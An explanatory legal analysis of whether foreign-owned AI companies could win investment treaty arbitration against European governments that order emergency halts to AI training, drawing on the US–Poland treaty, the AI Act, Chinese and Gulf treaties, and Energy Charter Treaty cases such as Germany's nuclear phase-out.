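# Investment treaty claims by foreign AI companies against emergency halts in Europe

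## How a foreign company can sue a state over a halt to AI development

Investor–state arbitration lets a foreign investor sue the state where it has invested, with arbitrators deciding the case instead of that state's courts. The right to sue usually comes from an investment treaty, in which states promise certain treatment to each other's investors. The case normally ends in an award, a binding decision that either dismisses the claim or orders the state to pay. UNCTAD (2024), the United Nations body for trade and development, counted at least 1,332 known cases under such treaties by the end of 2023. ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment arbitration, administers many of them, and the largest share of its cases has traditionally come from oil, gas, mining and energy.

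An emergency halt is a binding order by a public authority to stop training, running or offering an AI system, temporarily or permanently. If a European government issued one, the foreign owners of the affected laboratories, data centres and cloud businesses might bring a claim under an investment treaty. No treaty claim over such a halt is publicly known. Eftekhar (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Disputes in Investment Treaty Arbitrations*, considers AI disputes of this kind very likely and lists data-centre closures and revoked AI licences among the possible triggers, but cites no actual case. Lightfoot, Nascimbene and Kryvoi (2026), in *Technology-Based Disputes and Investment Treaty Arbitration*, found relatively few claims by technology companies, most of them unrelated to new regulation, but predict growth. Two of the three are lawyers at Cooley, and commercial law firms earn fees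 from disputes, so their forecast deserves somewhat less weight. However, companies can keep threatened claims private, so the true number may be higher than the public one.

### Why states sign investment treaties

A foreign company cannot move its data centre out of the host state, where it has invested, when the government changes its policy. Without a treaty, the company can complain to the host state's courts or ask its home state, whose nationality it holds, to take up the matter. The home state may decline for political reasons unrelated to the merits, as the Commonwealth, an association of mostly former British territories, points out. To attract foreign capital, governments sign treaties that let investors sue the host state on their own initiative.

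In the preamble to their bilateral investment treaty (BIT), Poland and the United States expected agreed treatment of investors to stimulate the flow of private capital, and they recognised Poland's wish to privatise its economy (World Trade Institute, *Poland – United States of America BIT*, 1990). The treaty took effect in August 1994 and nearly ended when Poland joined the EU in 2004. Colin Powell, then US Secretary of State, explained in a letter printed in the U.S. Senate's *Additional Protocol Concerning Business and Economic Relations with Poland* (2004) that the European Commission would have required Poland to terminate the treaty if it were not amended. The two countries amended it, and UNCTAD's *Poland – United States of America BIT* (1990) lists it as in force.

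Either government can end the US–Poland treaty on one year's notice, but a sunset clause protects investments made before the notice for another ten years. A government that ordered a halt and then withdrew from the treaty would therefore still face the claim.

Other treaties have many parties. The most important of these for the closest precedents is the Energy Charter Treaty (ECT) of 1994, which protects investments in the energy sector. A claim against an EU member state is intra-EU if the investor comes from another member state, and extra-EU if the investor comes from outside the EU, as when an American company sues Poland. EU law has largely blocked intra-EU claims, and the Commission may treat payment of an intra-EU award as state aid, a public advantage to selected firms that EU law forbids unless the Commission approves it.

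Western European states faced 13% of new investment cases at ICSID in its fiscal year 2026, and states in Eastern Europe and Central Asia faced another 20%, according to HSF Kramer's *ICSID caseload statistics 2026* (2026).

### What a halt could legally be

The EU has its own power over general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and underlie most chatbots. Under *Article 93* of the AI Act (the EU's main law on AI), as published by the European Commission, the Commission may request that a provider restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. It may also request mitigation measures where an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level. The power applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*. Although the Act calls this a request, Article 101 allows the Commission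 to fine a provider that does not comply.

This power probably does not extend to a training run. The Act defines making a model available on the market as supplying it for distribution or use there in the course of a commercial activity, and Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* includes that definition in the text of the article. A developer has not yet supplied a model that is still in training, so the Commission would have nothing to restrict, withdraw or recall. The mitigation power is worded more loosely. If the Commission evaluated a released model, found a systemic risk and asked the developer to stop training its successor, that could be called mitigation. But this stretches the text, and Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The safer reading is that Article 93 lets the Commission take a model off the European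 market but not stop the development of a new one. Commission orders also raise the question of whether the EU or a member state is responsible for them.

A national government could instead use its own emergency or security law to order the operator of a data centre to stop certain work. Lightfoot and colleagues describe a comparable emergency order by the Dutch economics ministry against Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip maker that now threatens a claim of US$8 billion. The United Kingdom is outside the AI Act, and a halt there would probably take the form of a direction, which is a minister's written order to named companies under a statute. British ministers used directions in 2022 to make telecoms operators remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks. A direction against AI training would need a statute that covers it.

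OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in 2026, but these were the companies' own decisions, and a treaty claim requires an act of the state. The distinction is less clear under Article 93, which lets a provider in talks with the Commission offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and lets the Commission then make them binding by decision. A company that had offered to pause would find it hard to argue later that the pause was imposed on it.

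### An invented example in Poland

Suppose a US-owned company has built a data centre in Poland that yields €800 million a year in net operating cash flow. The Polish government orders AI training there to stop, either for 12 months or permanently. Much of the outcome would depend on the government's reasons, its evidence of danger and its treatment of Polish-owned data centres, which this example leaves unspecified.

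### From the notice of dispute to the hearing

A claim usually begins with a notice of dispute, a letter in which the investor describes its complaint and invites talks. Article IX of the US–Poland treaty requires the parties to try consultation and negotiation first, and the investor can start arbitration only six months after the dispute arose. Some disputes end before arbitration. Uber sent Colombia a notice in December 2019 after an order against its ride-hailing business. Lightfoot and colleagues report that a Colombian appeals court revoked the order a few months later and that no arbitration followed. The episode is poor evidence that the notice worked, because the order was revoked by a court rather than the government.

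The treaty also bars the owner from arbitration if it has already brought the dispute before the Polish courts or administrative tribunals. A Polish court might cancel the halt order, which arbitrators would rarely do, so a company that wants its machines running again has good reason to go to court first. By doing so, it may lose the treaty route. Its lawyers might argue that the Polish subsidiary's appeal and the American parent's treaty claim are separate disputes, but the wording of Article IX does not settle the question.

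The owner could not use the ICSID Convention, because Poland is not among the 158 members in ICSID's *Contracting States and Measures Taken by Them* (2026). Most descriptions of investment arbitration assume this 1965 treaty, which has its own procedure and enforcement system. The owner would have to use either ICSID's Additional Facility, a separate set of rules for cases outside the Convention, or the arbitration rules of UNCITRAL, the UN commission on trade law. Poland accepted both in advance when it signed its treaty with the United States. italaw's *Poland-United States Business and Economic Relations Treaty* lists two earlier American claims against Poland, by the food company Cargill and by the investors David Minnotte and Robert Lewis, and both went through the Additional Facility.

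Tribunals in these cases usually have three members. Each side appoints one, and they agree on a president. If they can't agree, an outside authority appoints one. The parties then exchange written arguments and evidence before a hearing. Steptoe's *Overview of procedure in ICSID arbitration* describes much the same structure under ICSID and UNCITRAL rules.

The six-month wait and the appointment of arbitrators would take up most of a 12-month halt, so the hearing would very probably come after the order had expired. In one extreme case, the technology company Unisys filed a claim against Argentina in 2003 that was discontinued only in August 2022.

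### Jurisdiction

The arbitrators can judge the halt only if they have jurisdiction, the legal power to decide the case. This requires the claimant to hold the right nationality and own an investment in the host state's territory. The data centre easily qualifies as an investment, since the US–Poland treaty covers companies, shares, tangible property, trade secrets and permits. Article IX also allows an American-owned Polish subsidiary to claim as if it were American.

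An AI company without a building in the country would have a harder time bringing a claim. In a case that the drug maker Apotex brought against the United States, the tribunal held that making products in Canada for sale in the United States was trade, not investment. A firm that serves Polish customers from servers in Virginia might lose all its Polish revenue in a halt and still have no claim. Lightfoot and colleagues think that local subsidiaries, customers and contracts could establish the required link to the territory, but tribunals have differed on how much is enough.

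### The promises that a halt might break

At the merits stage, arbitrators decide whether the state broke a treaty promise. One such promise concerns expropriation, the taking of an investment by the state. Expropriation is direct when the state takes title, and indirect when the owner keeps title but a measure removes substantially all the value or control. Article VII of the US–Poland treaty allows Poland to expropriate only for a public purpose, without discrimination, with due process and against payment of fair market value.

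The permanent order could amount to indirect expropriation, depending on what else the building can be used for. Computers that train models can also run finished ones or serve other cloud customers. If that work earned most of the old cash flow, the owner would not have lost substantially all of the investment's value. The expropriation claim against the 12-month order is even weaker, because the owner gets its business back. That order falls somewhere between two cases discussed by Lightfoot and colleagues, who doubt that a week-long block of social media in Sri Lanka lasted long enough to count as expropriation but say a prolonged block without apparent public purpose might.

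Fair and equitable treatment prohibits a state from treating investors in an arbitrary, disproportionate or unfair way. Tribunals often read it to protect legitimate expectations, meaning what an investor could reasonably rely on, given the state's assurances and the law when it invested. A breach does not require the loss of the whole investment, so this would be the natural claim against the 12-month order. The owner would cite its permits and any letters in which officials welcomed the project. Poland would reply that no investor can expect the law to stay the same, especially in AI.

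Most treaties also forbid discrimination. A state must treat foreign investors no worse than it treats investors in like circumstances from its own country (national treatment) or from third countries (most-favoured-nation treatment). If Poland stopped the American data centre but let a Polish competitor continue the same training, the American owner could bring a national treatment claim. Treaties also commonly promise full protection and security, which obliges the state to protect investments from harm, such as a physical attack on the building, but this would matter less here. If Poland had signed an agreement with the owner about the data centre, the owner could also rely on Article II, in which each state promises to observe its obligations towards investments.

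### The state's defences

Under the police powers doctrine, good-faith, non-discriminatory regulation for public welfare is not expropriation and needs no compensation. A government that halted dangerous AI training at every data centre, whoever owned it, would start with a good defence. Lightfoot and colleagues expect that defence to depend on proportionality, meaning whether the danger justified such a severe measure.

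A security exception is a treaty clause that permits measures needed for essential security or public order. The one in Article XII of the US–Poland treaty covers measures "necessary" for those ends but does not say that the state may judge the necessity for itself, so arbitrators have room to review whether a measure was necessary. According to the U.S. Senate document, the two governments confirmed in 2004 that Poland's essential security interests may include interests deriving from its EU membership. This would help Poland if the danger were to Europe at large and not to Poland in particular.

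The defence of necessity comes from general international law, so a state can invoke it even where the treaty has no exception. It excuses a breach that was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, provided that the breach does not seriously impair another essential interest. The "only way" condition is the hardest to meet. The defence would fail if the owner could show that closer supervision or a limit on the size of training runs would have dealt with the danger.

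### Money, and seldom an end to the halt

If the owner wins, monetary damages are "the ordinary remedy", according to *Damages and ISDS Reform* (Bonnitcha, Langford and colleagues, 2025), and Álvarez-Zarate, Żenkiewicz and Turnbull describe other remedies as rare. A tribunal gave the reasoning in a case that the energy company LG&E brought against Argentina, quoted in Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Where there is a right, is there an effective remedy* (2023). Restoring LG&E's old position would have meant annulling or rewriting Argentine legislation. The tribunal thought it could not compel that without interfering unduly with Argentina's sovereignty, so it ordered compensation.

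Some arbitrators take a broader view of their powers. When Enron, another energy company, asked a tribunal to annul Argentine tax assessments, the tribunal held that it could in principle issue orders other than payment. Article IX of the US–Poland treaty does not limit arbitrators to awarding money either. An order to lift the halt is therefore possible but unlikely. A temporary order to suspend the halt during the case is also unlikely, because arbitrators would have to overrule the government before they had examined the danger.

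Poland could therefore keep the halt in place and pay compensation if it lost. The expected cost of a claim may still lead a government to delay, weaken or abandon a public measure, an effect that critics of the system call regulatory chill.

For expropriation, Article VII sets compensation at fair market value immediately before the measure or before news of it became public, whichever was earlier, plus interest. A fall in price caused by the halt therefore doesn't reduce the compensation. The treaty has no formula for other breaches, so tribunals usually follow the principle of full reparation from the *Chorzów Factory* judgment of 1928, under which compensation should put the investor in the financial position it would have been in without the breach.

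### Challenging and enforcing the award

A state that loses under the ICSID Convention can ask a special ICSID committee to annul the award, on narrow grounds such as corruption of an arbitrator or a manifest excess of powers. National courts cannot set such an award aside, and every member state must recognise and enforce it, as ICSID explains. These rules would not apply in the Polish example, and Poland would have to challenge the award in the courts of the country where the arbitration had its legal seat. The treaty requires that country to belong to the New York Convention of 1958, under which national courts enforce foreign arbitral awards.

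Those courts can refuse enforcement only on limited grounds, one of which is conflict with their country's public policy, and they do not rehear the case. Poland might argue that punishing a state for protecting people from a dangerous technology violates public policy. The owner could fairly answer that the award only requires Poland to pay money and leaves the protection in place. Poland also agreed in Article IX to carry out any award without delay. If it refused, the owner could ask courts in other countries to seize Polish state property there, although state immunity protects embassies and much other public property.

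## Which AI companies could claim, and against which European states

The American owner in the Polish example can rely on a treaty, but it would have none if its data centre were near Dublin or Frankfurt. UNCTAD's *United States of America*, a list of US investment treaties, includes nine in force with EU member states: Poland, Czechia, Slovakia, Romania, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. The United States signed them between 1990 and 1998, as these countries moved away from communism. It has no such treaty with Germany, France, Ireland, the Netherlands or the United Kingdom.

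The United States has no investment treaty with Britain or Ireland, which is a serious gap for AI because the best-known American laboratories chose those countries. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic run their EU business from Dublin. If Britain or Ireland ordered a halt, the American owners could go to the local courts or ask the US government to intervene, but they could not start a treaty arbitration in their own name. The United States does have older treaties of friendship and commerce with several western European countries, but only the governments can bring claims against each other under those treaties.

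### Chinese and Gulf owners

The EU took over investment policy from its members in 2009 but let them keep their older treaties with non-EU countries. *Notices from Member States* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2020) lists the treaties that members reported to the Commission, going back as far as Belgium's 1976 treaty with what was then Zaire.

China has investment treaties with every EU member state except Ireland. *When the Dragon comes Home to Roost* (Gáspár-Szilágyi 2024) compares all 25 (Belgium and Luxembourg share one). Twelve allow investors to bring arbitration over treaty breaches in general. These cover Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium, Luxembourg, Spain, Portugal, Sweden, Finland, Czechia, Latvia, Cyprus and Malta. Huawei is bringing a claim under the treaty with Sweden. The treaties with Italy, Denmark, Austria and Bulgaria do not provide for investor–state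 arbitration.

Six other treaties, including Poland's, allow arbitration only over the amount of compensation for an expropriation. A Chinese owner of the Polish data centre therefore couldn't claim that a 12-month halt was unfair. It could try to claim for expropriation after a permanent halt. But tribunals disagree on whether such a clause lets them decide that an expropriation took place, or only how much the state owes once it has admitted one. These early treaties also don't explicitly mention indirect expropriation. Under the Greek, Hungarian and Romanian treaties, arbitration depends on a further agreement with the state. Gáspár-Szilágyi calls the Hungarian and Romanian treaties more permissive than others from the same period, but a government that has just halted a Chinese company's work has little reason to agree to arbitration.

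Of the 25 treaties, only those with Germany, Portugal, Finland and Austria have a clause for security or public order. France's treaty gives Chinese investors full access to arbitration and has no such clause, so France would have to defend a halt with the police powers doctrine or necessity. Poland is better protected against American claims in this respect, because its treaty with the United States has a security exception.

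So Chinese companies can go to arbitration in several large economies where American companies cannot. They also have less invested there. In 2016, investors from the United States and Canada controlled 29% of the EU companies under non-EU control, according to Commission figures cited by Gáspár-Szilágyi. Investors from China, Hong Kong and Macao controlled 9.5%, with only 3% of the assets. Chinese direct investment in the EU and Britain then fell from €47.4 billion in 2016 to €10.6 billion in 2021. These figures predate the boom in AI data centres, but I know of no reason to think that the boom has put Chinese investment ahead of North American investment.

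Gulf investors may matter more than American ones. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, is a partner in a planned AI campus near Paris, and France and Germany have had investment treaties with the United Arab Emirates since the 1990s. If France halted work at such a campus, an Emirati shareholder could have a treaty claim even if an American shareholder had none. The arbitration terms differ among the Gulf treaties, so each would need checking.

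### Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom

Newer trade agreements have done little to fill the gaps. The EU–Japan agreement, in force since 2019, has no investor–state arbitration. The EU–Canada agreement provides for a permanent investment court, but the court cannot start work until every EU member state has ratified the agreement. Until then, Canadian companies can still bring claims under Canada's older treaties with eight member states, including Poland, Czechia and Romania.

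Britain negotiates its own treaties and joined the Pacific trade pact (CPTPP) in December 2024. The pact's investment chapter allows arbitration, so Japanese and Singaporean investors can sue the United Kingdom, although Japanese investors cannot sue Germany or France outside the energy sector. SoftBank, the Japanese group that owns the British AI chip maker Graphcore, could be a claimant. Britain agreed with Australia and New Zealand not to apply the arbitration provisions between them. The pact applies only between Britain and members that have ratified its accession, which Canada had not done when Britain joined. The United States is not a member. Britain's 1986 treaty with China is of the old type, which allows arbitration only over the amount of compensation.

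The table shows whether an investor from each home state could take an AI halt to arbitration, leaving aside the Energy Charter Treaty.

| Host state | United States | China | Japan | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czechia, Latvia | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Poland, Slovakia, Croatia | Yes | Amount of compensation only | No | Yes |
| Romania | Yes | Only if the state agrees | No | Yes |
| Estonia, Lithuania | Yes | Amount of compensation only | No | No |
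| Bulgaria | Yes | No | No | No |
| Germany, France, the Netherlands | No | Yes | No | No |
| Ireland | No | No | No | No |
| United Kingdom | No | Amount of compensation only | Yes | Only once Canada has ratified British membership of the CPTPP |

Ireland stands out. It has almost no investment treaties, and it hosts a large share of the American technology industry in Europe.

### Holding the investment through another country

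A company with a "no" in the table may still be able to claim through a holding company in another country. Treaties usually give a company the nationality of the country where it is incorporated, and many protect investments that the investor owns indirectly. An American laboratory could hold its London subsidiary through a Singaporean company, which could then claim against Britain under the CPTPP. Many American groups hold their European businesses through Irish or Dutch companies, but a claim by one of those companies against Germany or France would be an intra-EU claim, which EU law largely blocks.

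Law firms already recommend this kind of planning. Quinn Emanuel's *AI Data Center Buildout* (2026) advises investors to settle their treaty coverage while arranging finance. The firm says a genuine structure can qualify for protection even if the treaty influenced the choice of country, provided the investor sets it up before a dispute is foreseeable. The client alert is marketing, but this advice is consistent with the leading case.

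In *Philip Morris v Australia*, the tribunal held that a company abuses its rights if it restructures to gain treaty protection when a specific dispute is already reasonably foreseeable. The Australian government announced in April 2010 that it would require plain packaging for cigarettes. At the time, a Swiss company in the Philip Morris group owned the Australian business. In February 2011 the group transferred the business to its Hong Kong company, which then brought a claim under the treaty between Hong Kong and Australia. Philip Morris gave other reasons for the transfer, such as tax, but the tribunal found that treaty protection was the main reason, if not the only one. It dismissed the claim in December 2015 without ruling on the packaging law.

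General political talk about stopping AI would probably not make a dispute foreseeable, since every regulated industry faces such talk. A minister's announcement or a published draft order probably would. Philip Morris restructured ten months after the announcement, but a government facing an emergency might give a few days' notice or none. The period in which restructuring counts as abuse would then be very short, and a company that had moved its shares a month before the halt might still be able to claim. Oddly, the *Philip Morris* rule would give the least help to the government with the most urgent reason to act.

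Denial-of-benefits clauses give states a second protection by letting them withhold a treaty's benefits from companies with only a formal link to the home state. Under Article I of the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Republic of Poland* (1990), Poland can deny benefits to an American company if nationals of a third country control it and it has no substantial business activities in the United States. A Chinese developer therefore could not safely rely on a shell company in Delaware. An American laboratory with a large foreign shareholder would normally be safe because its staff and offices are in the United States, unless nationals of a country with which Poland has no normal economic relations control it. "Control" has a wide meaning, and a "substantial interest" can be enough to establish it.

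The CPTPP has a similar clause. The Singaporean company above would need substantial business, not just a letterbox office, in Singapore or another member country apart from Britain. Tribunals have disagreed on whether a state can still invoke such a clause after the investor has filed its claim, so a careful government would invoke it before then.

### Borrowing an arbitration clause from another treaty

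Most-favoured-nation clauses may also help investors whose own treaty limits arbitration. If Poland offers American investors full arbitration, a Chinese investor could argue that Poland's promise to treat Chinese investors no worse entitles it to the same. In *Maffezini v Spain* (2000), a tribunal let an Argentine investor rely on the better arbitration terms in Spain's treaty with Chile. Other tribunals have refused to allow this, often reasoning that a state must consent expressly to each kind of arbitration.

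On 26 June 2026 the Swedish Supreme Court ruled largely in favour of an investor with British and Georgian nationality who had sued Georgia under its treaty with the United Kingdom, as Mondaq's *A new landmark ruling with potentially far-reaching effects on international arbitration* reports. That treaty offered only ICSID arbitration, which the ICSID Convention bars people from using against their own country. He therefore invoked the option of arbitration in Stockholm from Georgia's treaty with Belgium and Luxembourg. A majority of the arbitrators accepted this in 2022, but the Svea Court of Appeal reversed their decision in 2024.

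The Supreme Court held that a most-favoured-nation clause can supply a state's consent to arbitration, depending on its wording. This case was easier than most because the clause in the UK–Georgia treaty expressly covered a list of articles that included the one on disputes. The court then asked whether the other treaty's procedure was more favourable overall. That procedure had a longer waiting period and no option of mediation, but the court gave the most weight to the choice of forums it offered investors. An investor who borrows a procedure must accept all of it, including the less favourable conditions. The court sent the case back to the Court of Appeal to check whether the investor in this case had met those conditions.

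The ruling would help some AI companies more than others. A Chinese owner in Poland has a treaty with a limited arbitration clause and could argue for the wider clause in the American treaty. It would still have to show that the most-favoured-nation clause in the Chinese treaty covers dispute settlement. A Chinese owner in Italy would have to import a right to arbitration that its own treaty lacks, which Gáspár-Szilágyi considers unlikely but not impossible. The ruling would not help an American company in Germany, because it has no investment treaty to rely on.

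The ruling is binding only within the Swedish legal system, so it matters most for arbitrations seated in Sweden. That is a sizeable group, since 121 bilateral treaties and the Energy Charter Treaty name the Stockholm arbitration institute as a forum.

### What counts as an investment

The ICSID Convention does not define "investment", and many tribunals use the criteria from *Salini v Morocco* (2001). Under these, the investor must have contributed money or other assets for a significant time, at some risk, and in a way that helped the host state's economy. Poland is outside the Convention, so the list of assets in its treaty matters more, though Lightfoot and colleagues note that tribunals outside ICSID also tend to look for contribution, duration and risk.

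A data centre passes these tests, but different companies may own the land, the building, the chips and the customer contracts, with financing from lenders and investment funds. As Quinn Emanuel points out, each company or investor needs its own protected investment and a suitable nationality. If an American fund had leased the chips to a German operator in Poland, the fund might have a treaty claim for the chips, while the German operator's claim for its lost business would be intra-EU.

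A research laboratory with staff but no servers would usually qualify through its local subsidiary. The salaries, equipment and years of work would count as the contribution. But much of the laboratory's value lies in people who could continue their research in another country, which would reduce the loss the owner could prove.

A minority stake can also be an investment. The US–Poland treaty covers "shares of stock" without setting a minimum, so an American company with 10% of a Polish laboratory could claim for the damage to its own shares. An investor that owns its stake through a chain of several companies is less certain to have a claim. States sometimes argue that such an interest is too remote, and the answer depends on how far the treaty protects indirect ownership.

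Model weights, the numbers set during a model's training, can be worth more than the building that houses them. The US–Poland treaty protects trade secrets, which should include weights that the company keeps confidential. No published award has decided whether data or software can be a protected investment, but *Einarsson v Canada*, a pending case about an exploration company's seismic data, may bring the first ruling on data. Lightfoot and colleagues doubt that personal data qualifies, since many legal systems do not treat it as property. Weights seem more likely to qualify, because the company produced them itself and can exclude others from using them.

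Even if weights count as an investment, a halt might do them little harm, because the company can copy them to another country and run them there unless the order forbids that too. A company that can do this would struggle to show that Poland had removed substantially all of the weights' value. An unfinished training run is more vulnerable, because a long interruption could leave the half-trained model out of date before the company could sell it.

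### What counts as being in the territory

The investment must also be in the host state, and a company that reaches its customers over the internet may have only revenue there. Lightfoot and colleagues give the example of PayPal, which operates in about 200 countries and regions but has a physical presence in 29.

Tribunals have rejected claims where the claimant's whole business was in its home country. Apotex, with its factory in Canada, is one example. In *Bayview v Mexico*, Texan water users complained that Mexico had kept river water from them. The tribunal refused to hear the case because it found that their investments were entirely in the United States.

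Other tribunals have accepted modest links to the host state. The inspection company SGS performed most of its services for the Philippines abroad, but it had a liaison office there with several employees, and the tribunal found this sufficient. In *LESI v Algeria*, the tribunal said that an investor can commit some of its resources at home if they are for a project in the host state. Another tribunal treated a French bank's loans to borrowers in the Dominican Republic as investments there, although the bank had paid the money out from France.

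A long cloud contract falls between these cases. Suppose an American company agreed to supply a Polish hospital network with computing power for ten years, built special systems for it and placed some of the equipment in Warsaw. The company could point to a contribution, a long duration and a risk, and SGS and LESI would support its argument that the investment was in Poland. If the hospitals instead bought standard capacity in Virginia by the month, the company would be an exporter selling to ordinary customers.

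Lightfoot and colleagues suggest that any substantial operation or economic impact in the host state will probably be enough to count as an investment. That seems too broad. Apotex had a substantial American market and still lost, and if sales alone were enough, the distinction between trade and investment would almost disappear. Eftekhar argues more narrowly that a company selling subscriptions to a general-purpose model may have an investment where the host state required it to obtain a licence or install servers. This is more plausible, because the company would have acquired a right or put equipment in the country. The EU's AI Act places duties on foreign providers of such models but doesn't generally require them to obtain a licence or install servers.

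The US–Poland treaty defines the sale of goods and services as "commercial activity", distinct from investment, and Article III requires fair and equitable treatment for this activity too. An American firm that sold model access from Virginia could therefore argue that a Polish halt broke the treaty. But Article IX allows arbitration only for disputes about an investment, so the firm could not take that claim to arbitration.

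Companies that have not yet invested face a similar problem. Under Article IX of the US-Poland treaty, a decision to deny entry to an investment is not an investment dispute, so Poland could refuse permission for a planned American data centre with much less legal risk than if it halted an existing one. Of China's treaties with European states, only the one with Finland protects investors who are still setting up.

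### Owning it on the day of the order

The investor must also have owned the investment when the state acted. Abdallah Andraous lost a case against the Netherlands on this point in May 2026. He had received shares in 2011 in the holding company of Ennia, an insurance group in Curaçao. In July 2018 a court there declared an emergency at the central bank's request, and the central bank took control of the group because it believed the insurers were short of capital. Andraous lost his management posts and claimed under the treaty between the Netherlands and Lebanon.

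But he had transferred the shares to a foundation in December 2015. Mondaq reports that the tribunal held he had no investment left when the emergency began. He was at most a possible beneficiary of the foundation, whose board could decide whether to pay him anything. His claims for lost salary and pension also failed, because an ordinary job is not an investment. The tribunal also refused to let him use a most-favoured-nation clause to bring in the property protections of the European Convention on Human Rights, which would have widened the treaty's definition of an investment.

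The tribunal did not decide whether the emergency takeover was lawful, so the award is no precedent on the merits for or against an AI halt. In practice, it would exclude some of the people whom a halt would hurt. Employees who lost their jobs could not claim for their pay. Those promised shares at a later date would first have to prove an enforceable right to them. An investor who bought a data centre cheaply after the order would have trouble claiming for the order itself, since the damage came before the purchase.

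## Energy Charter Treaty claims over closed nuclear plants, coal plants and oil fields

European governments have closed nuclear reactors, coal plants and gas fields, and foreign owners have sued over several of these closures under the Energy Charter Treaty (ECT). Mondaq counts 162 arbitrations under the treaty by December 2023, about 70% of them intra-EU. The closure cases are the closest guide to what happens when a European state stops a lawful industry and the owners want compensation, but the treaty would protect very little of the AI industry.

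### Why an AI laboratory falls outside the treaty

The ECT protects investments associated with an "Economic Activity in the Energy Sector". The definition in Article 1(5), which the University of Oregon reproduces, runs from exploration and extraction through production, storage and transmission to the sale of energy products, including electricity. It also covers the distribution of heat to multiple premises. Alongside the treaty, the signatories adopted an understanding, printed in *European Energy Charter Treaty*, that the treaty confers no rights to engage in any other economic activity.

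The ECT doesn't protect a laboratory or an ordinary data centre that buys its power from the grid, because they use a great deal of electricity but don't produce or sell any. Some Nordic data centres sell their waste heat to district heating networks, and a lawyer could argue that the treaty's wording on heat covers this business. Even if the argument succeeded, the owner could claim only for lost heat sales, which are a tiny part of a data centre's earnings.

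### A power plant or grid connection built for a data centre

Some developers build gas plants next to their data centres because a large grid connection can take years to obtain. The understandings list the construction and operation of power plants among their examples of energy activities, and Article 1(5) does not require the producer to sell its electricity to the public. The plant's foreign owner could therefore reasonably argue that the plant is a protected investment, though no known award has dealt with a plant that serves a data centre.

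Proving a loss would be harder. Suppose a Japanese energy company owns a gas plant that supplies a data centre in Ireland, and Ireland halts AI training. If the plant has a grid connection, it could still sell its electricity to the grid, and the company would lose only the difference between the contract price and the market price. Many supply contracts require the customer to pay whether or not it takes the power, in which case the AI company would bear the loss. The energy company would lose heavily only if the plant had no grid connection and the contract had no such clause.

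An AI company that owned the plant itself would want to claim for the plant, the chips and the models as a single investment. The understanding about other economic activities is a good argument against that, and so is *Amto v Ukraine* (2008), in which a Latvian company owned a firm that did electrical work at a Ukrainian nuclear plant. The tribunal accepted the firm as a protected investment because its services were directly related to electricity production. But it said that a contract with an energy producer would not be enough if the work contracted for had no functional link to the energy sector. Training a model has no such link, no matter how much power it uses.

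A grid connection is a weaker basis for a claim than a power plant. The network operator usually owns the cables, and the data centre has only a contractual right to draw electricity. If the AI company had paid for and owned a substation, it could argue that the substation is part of "transmission" or "distribution". The claim would then cover only the substation, which a later user of the site could take over.

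### The withdrawals and the twenty-year sunset clause

Many European states have left the ECT, mainly because they thought it protected fossil fuels at the expense of climate policy. Italy left in 2016; France, Germany and Poland in December 2023; and the United Kingdom in April 2025. The EU, itself a party, left on 28 June 2025. The Netherlands left the same day, according to *Shell files new arbitration against the Netherlands over Groningen gas field closure*, a statement by SOMO, a Dutch research group that campaigns against investor–state arbitration. The EU's exit did not end its member states' membership, because they had joined separately. Mondaq still treats Ireland, Sweden, Belgium, Czechia and Romania, among others, as parties.

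After a country leaves the treaty, the sunset clause in Article 47(3) protects existing investments for another 20 years. Investors whose projects predate the withdrawal can sue Germany until December 2043, Britain until April 2045 and the Netherlands until June 2045. The clause would cover a power plant that a Japanese company built for a German data centre in 2022, but not one built in 2025. Most of the power plants planned for AI are recent projects, so the clause would help few of their owners.

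The investor's home state must also have joined the treaty. The United States, Canada, China and the United Arab Emirates never did, while Japan, Switzerland and Türkiye are parties. To sue an EU state under the treaty, an American company would in practice have to invest through a treaty country outside the EU. The sunset clause also covers investments that companies from a withdrawing state made in other treaty countries, so a British company that invested in Ireland before April 2025 keeps its protection there.

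The remaining parties have also amended the treaty. Since 3 September 2025 it has not protected new investments in coal, oil, gas and some electricity in the EU, so a gas plant built now for an Irish data centre would probably be unprotected. Existing fossil fuel investments in the EU will lose protection by the end of 2040. The new text confirms that good-faith public policy measures generally do not amount to indirect expropriation, and it limits fair and equitable treatment to a closed list of breaches. Ireland and Sweden should already be applying these amendments provisionally, according to Mondaq, but Belgium, Czechia and Finland have declined to.

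### Germany's nuclear shutdown after Fukushima

An earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan on 11 March 2011. A few months earlier, the German government had extended the lives of the country's reactors by an average of 12 years. Within days of the disaster, it announced a three-month moratorium, and regulators ordered the seven oldest reactors to stop for safety checks. An eighth, Krümmel, was already out of service. None of the eight restarted. The 13th Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act ended their right to produce electricity on 6 August 2011 and gave the other nine reactors closing dates up to the end of 2022.

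Germany's nuclear phase-out after the 2011 Fukushima accident is the closest precedent for an AI halt. Germany shut down a technology because of an accident on another continent, although its own plants had not failed. The Swedish state-owned energy company Vattenfall held shares in Krümmel and Brunsbüttel, two of the eight reactors closed in 2011, and in Brokdorf, which ran for ten more years. It filed a claim against Germany in May 2012. According to ICSID's *Order of the Tribunal Taking Note of the Discontinuance of the Proceeding* (2021), Vattenfall alleged unlawful expropriation, unfair and discriminatory treatment, a failure to protect its investments, and breaches of obligations that Germany had entered into with it. UNCTAD puts the claim at €4.7 billion.

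#### The moratorium in the German courts

Vattenfall's claim was about the August law. German courts ruled separately on the March moratorium, and their rulings could be as useful as the arbitration to a government planning an emergency halt. RWE, a German energy company, challenged the order to stop its Biblis plant. In 2013 the highest administrative court in the state of Hesse ruled the order unlawful, partly because the regulator had not heard the company first. RWE then sued for €235 million in damages. Its competitor E.ON had obeyed the moratorium without going to court, and later claimed about €380 million. A court in Hanover dismissed that claim in 2016 because E.ON could have avoided the loss by challenging the orders at the time.

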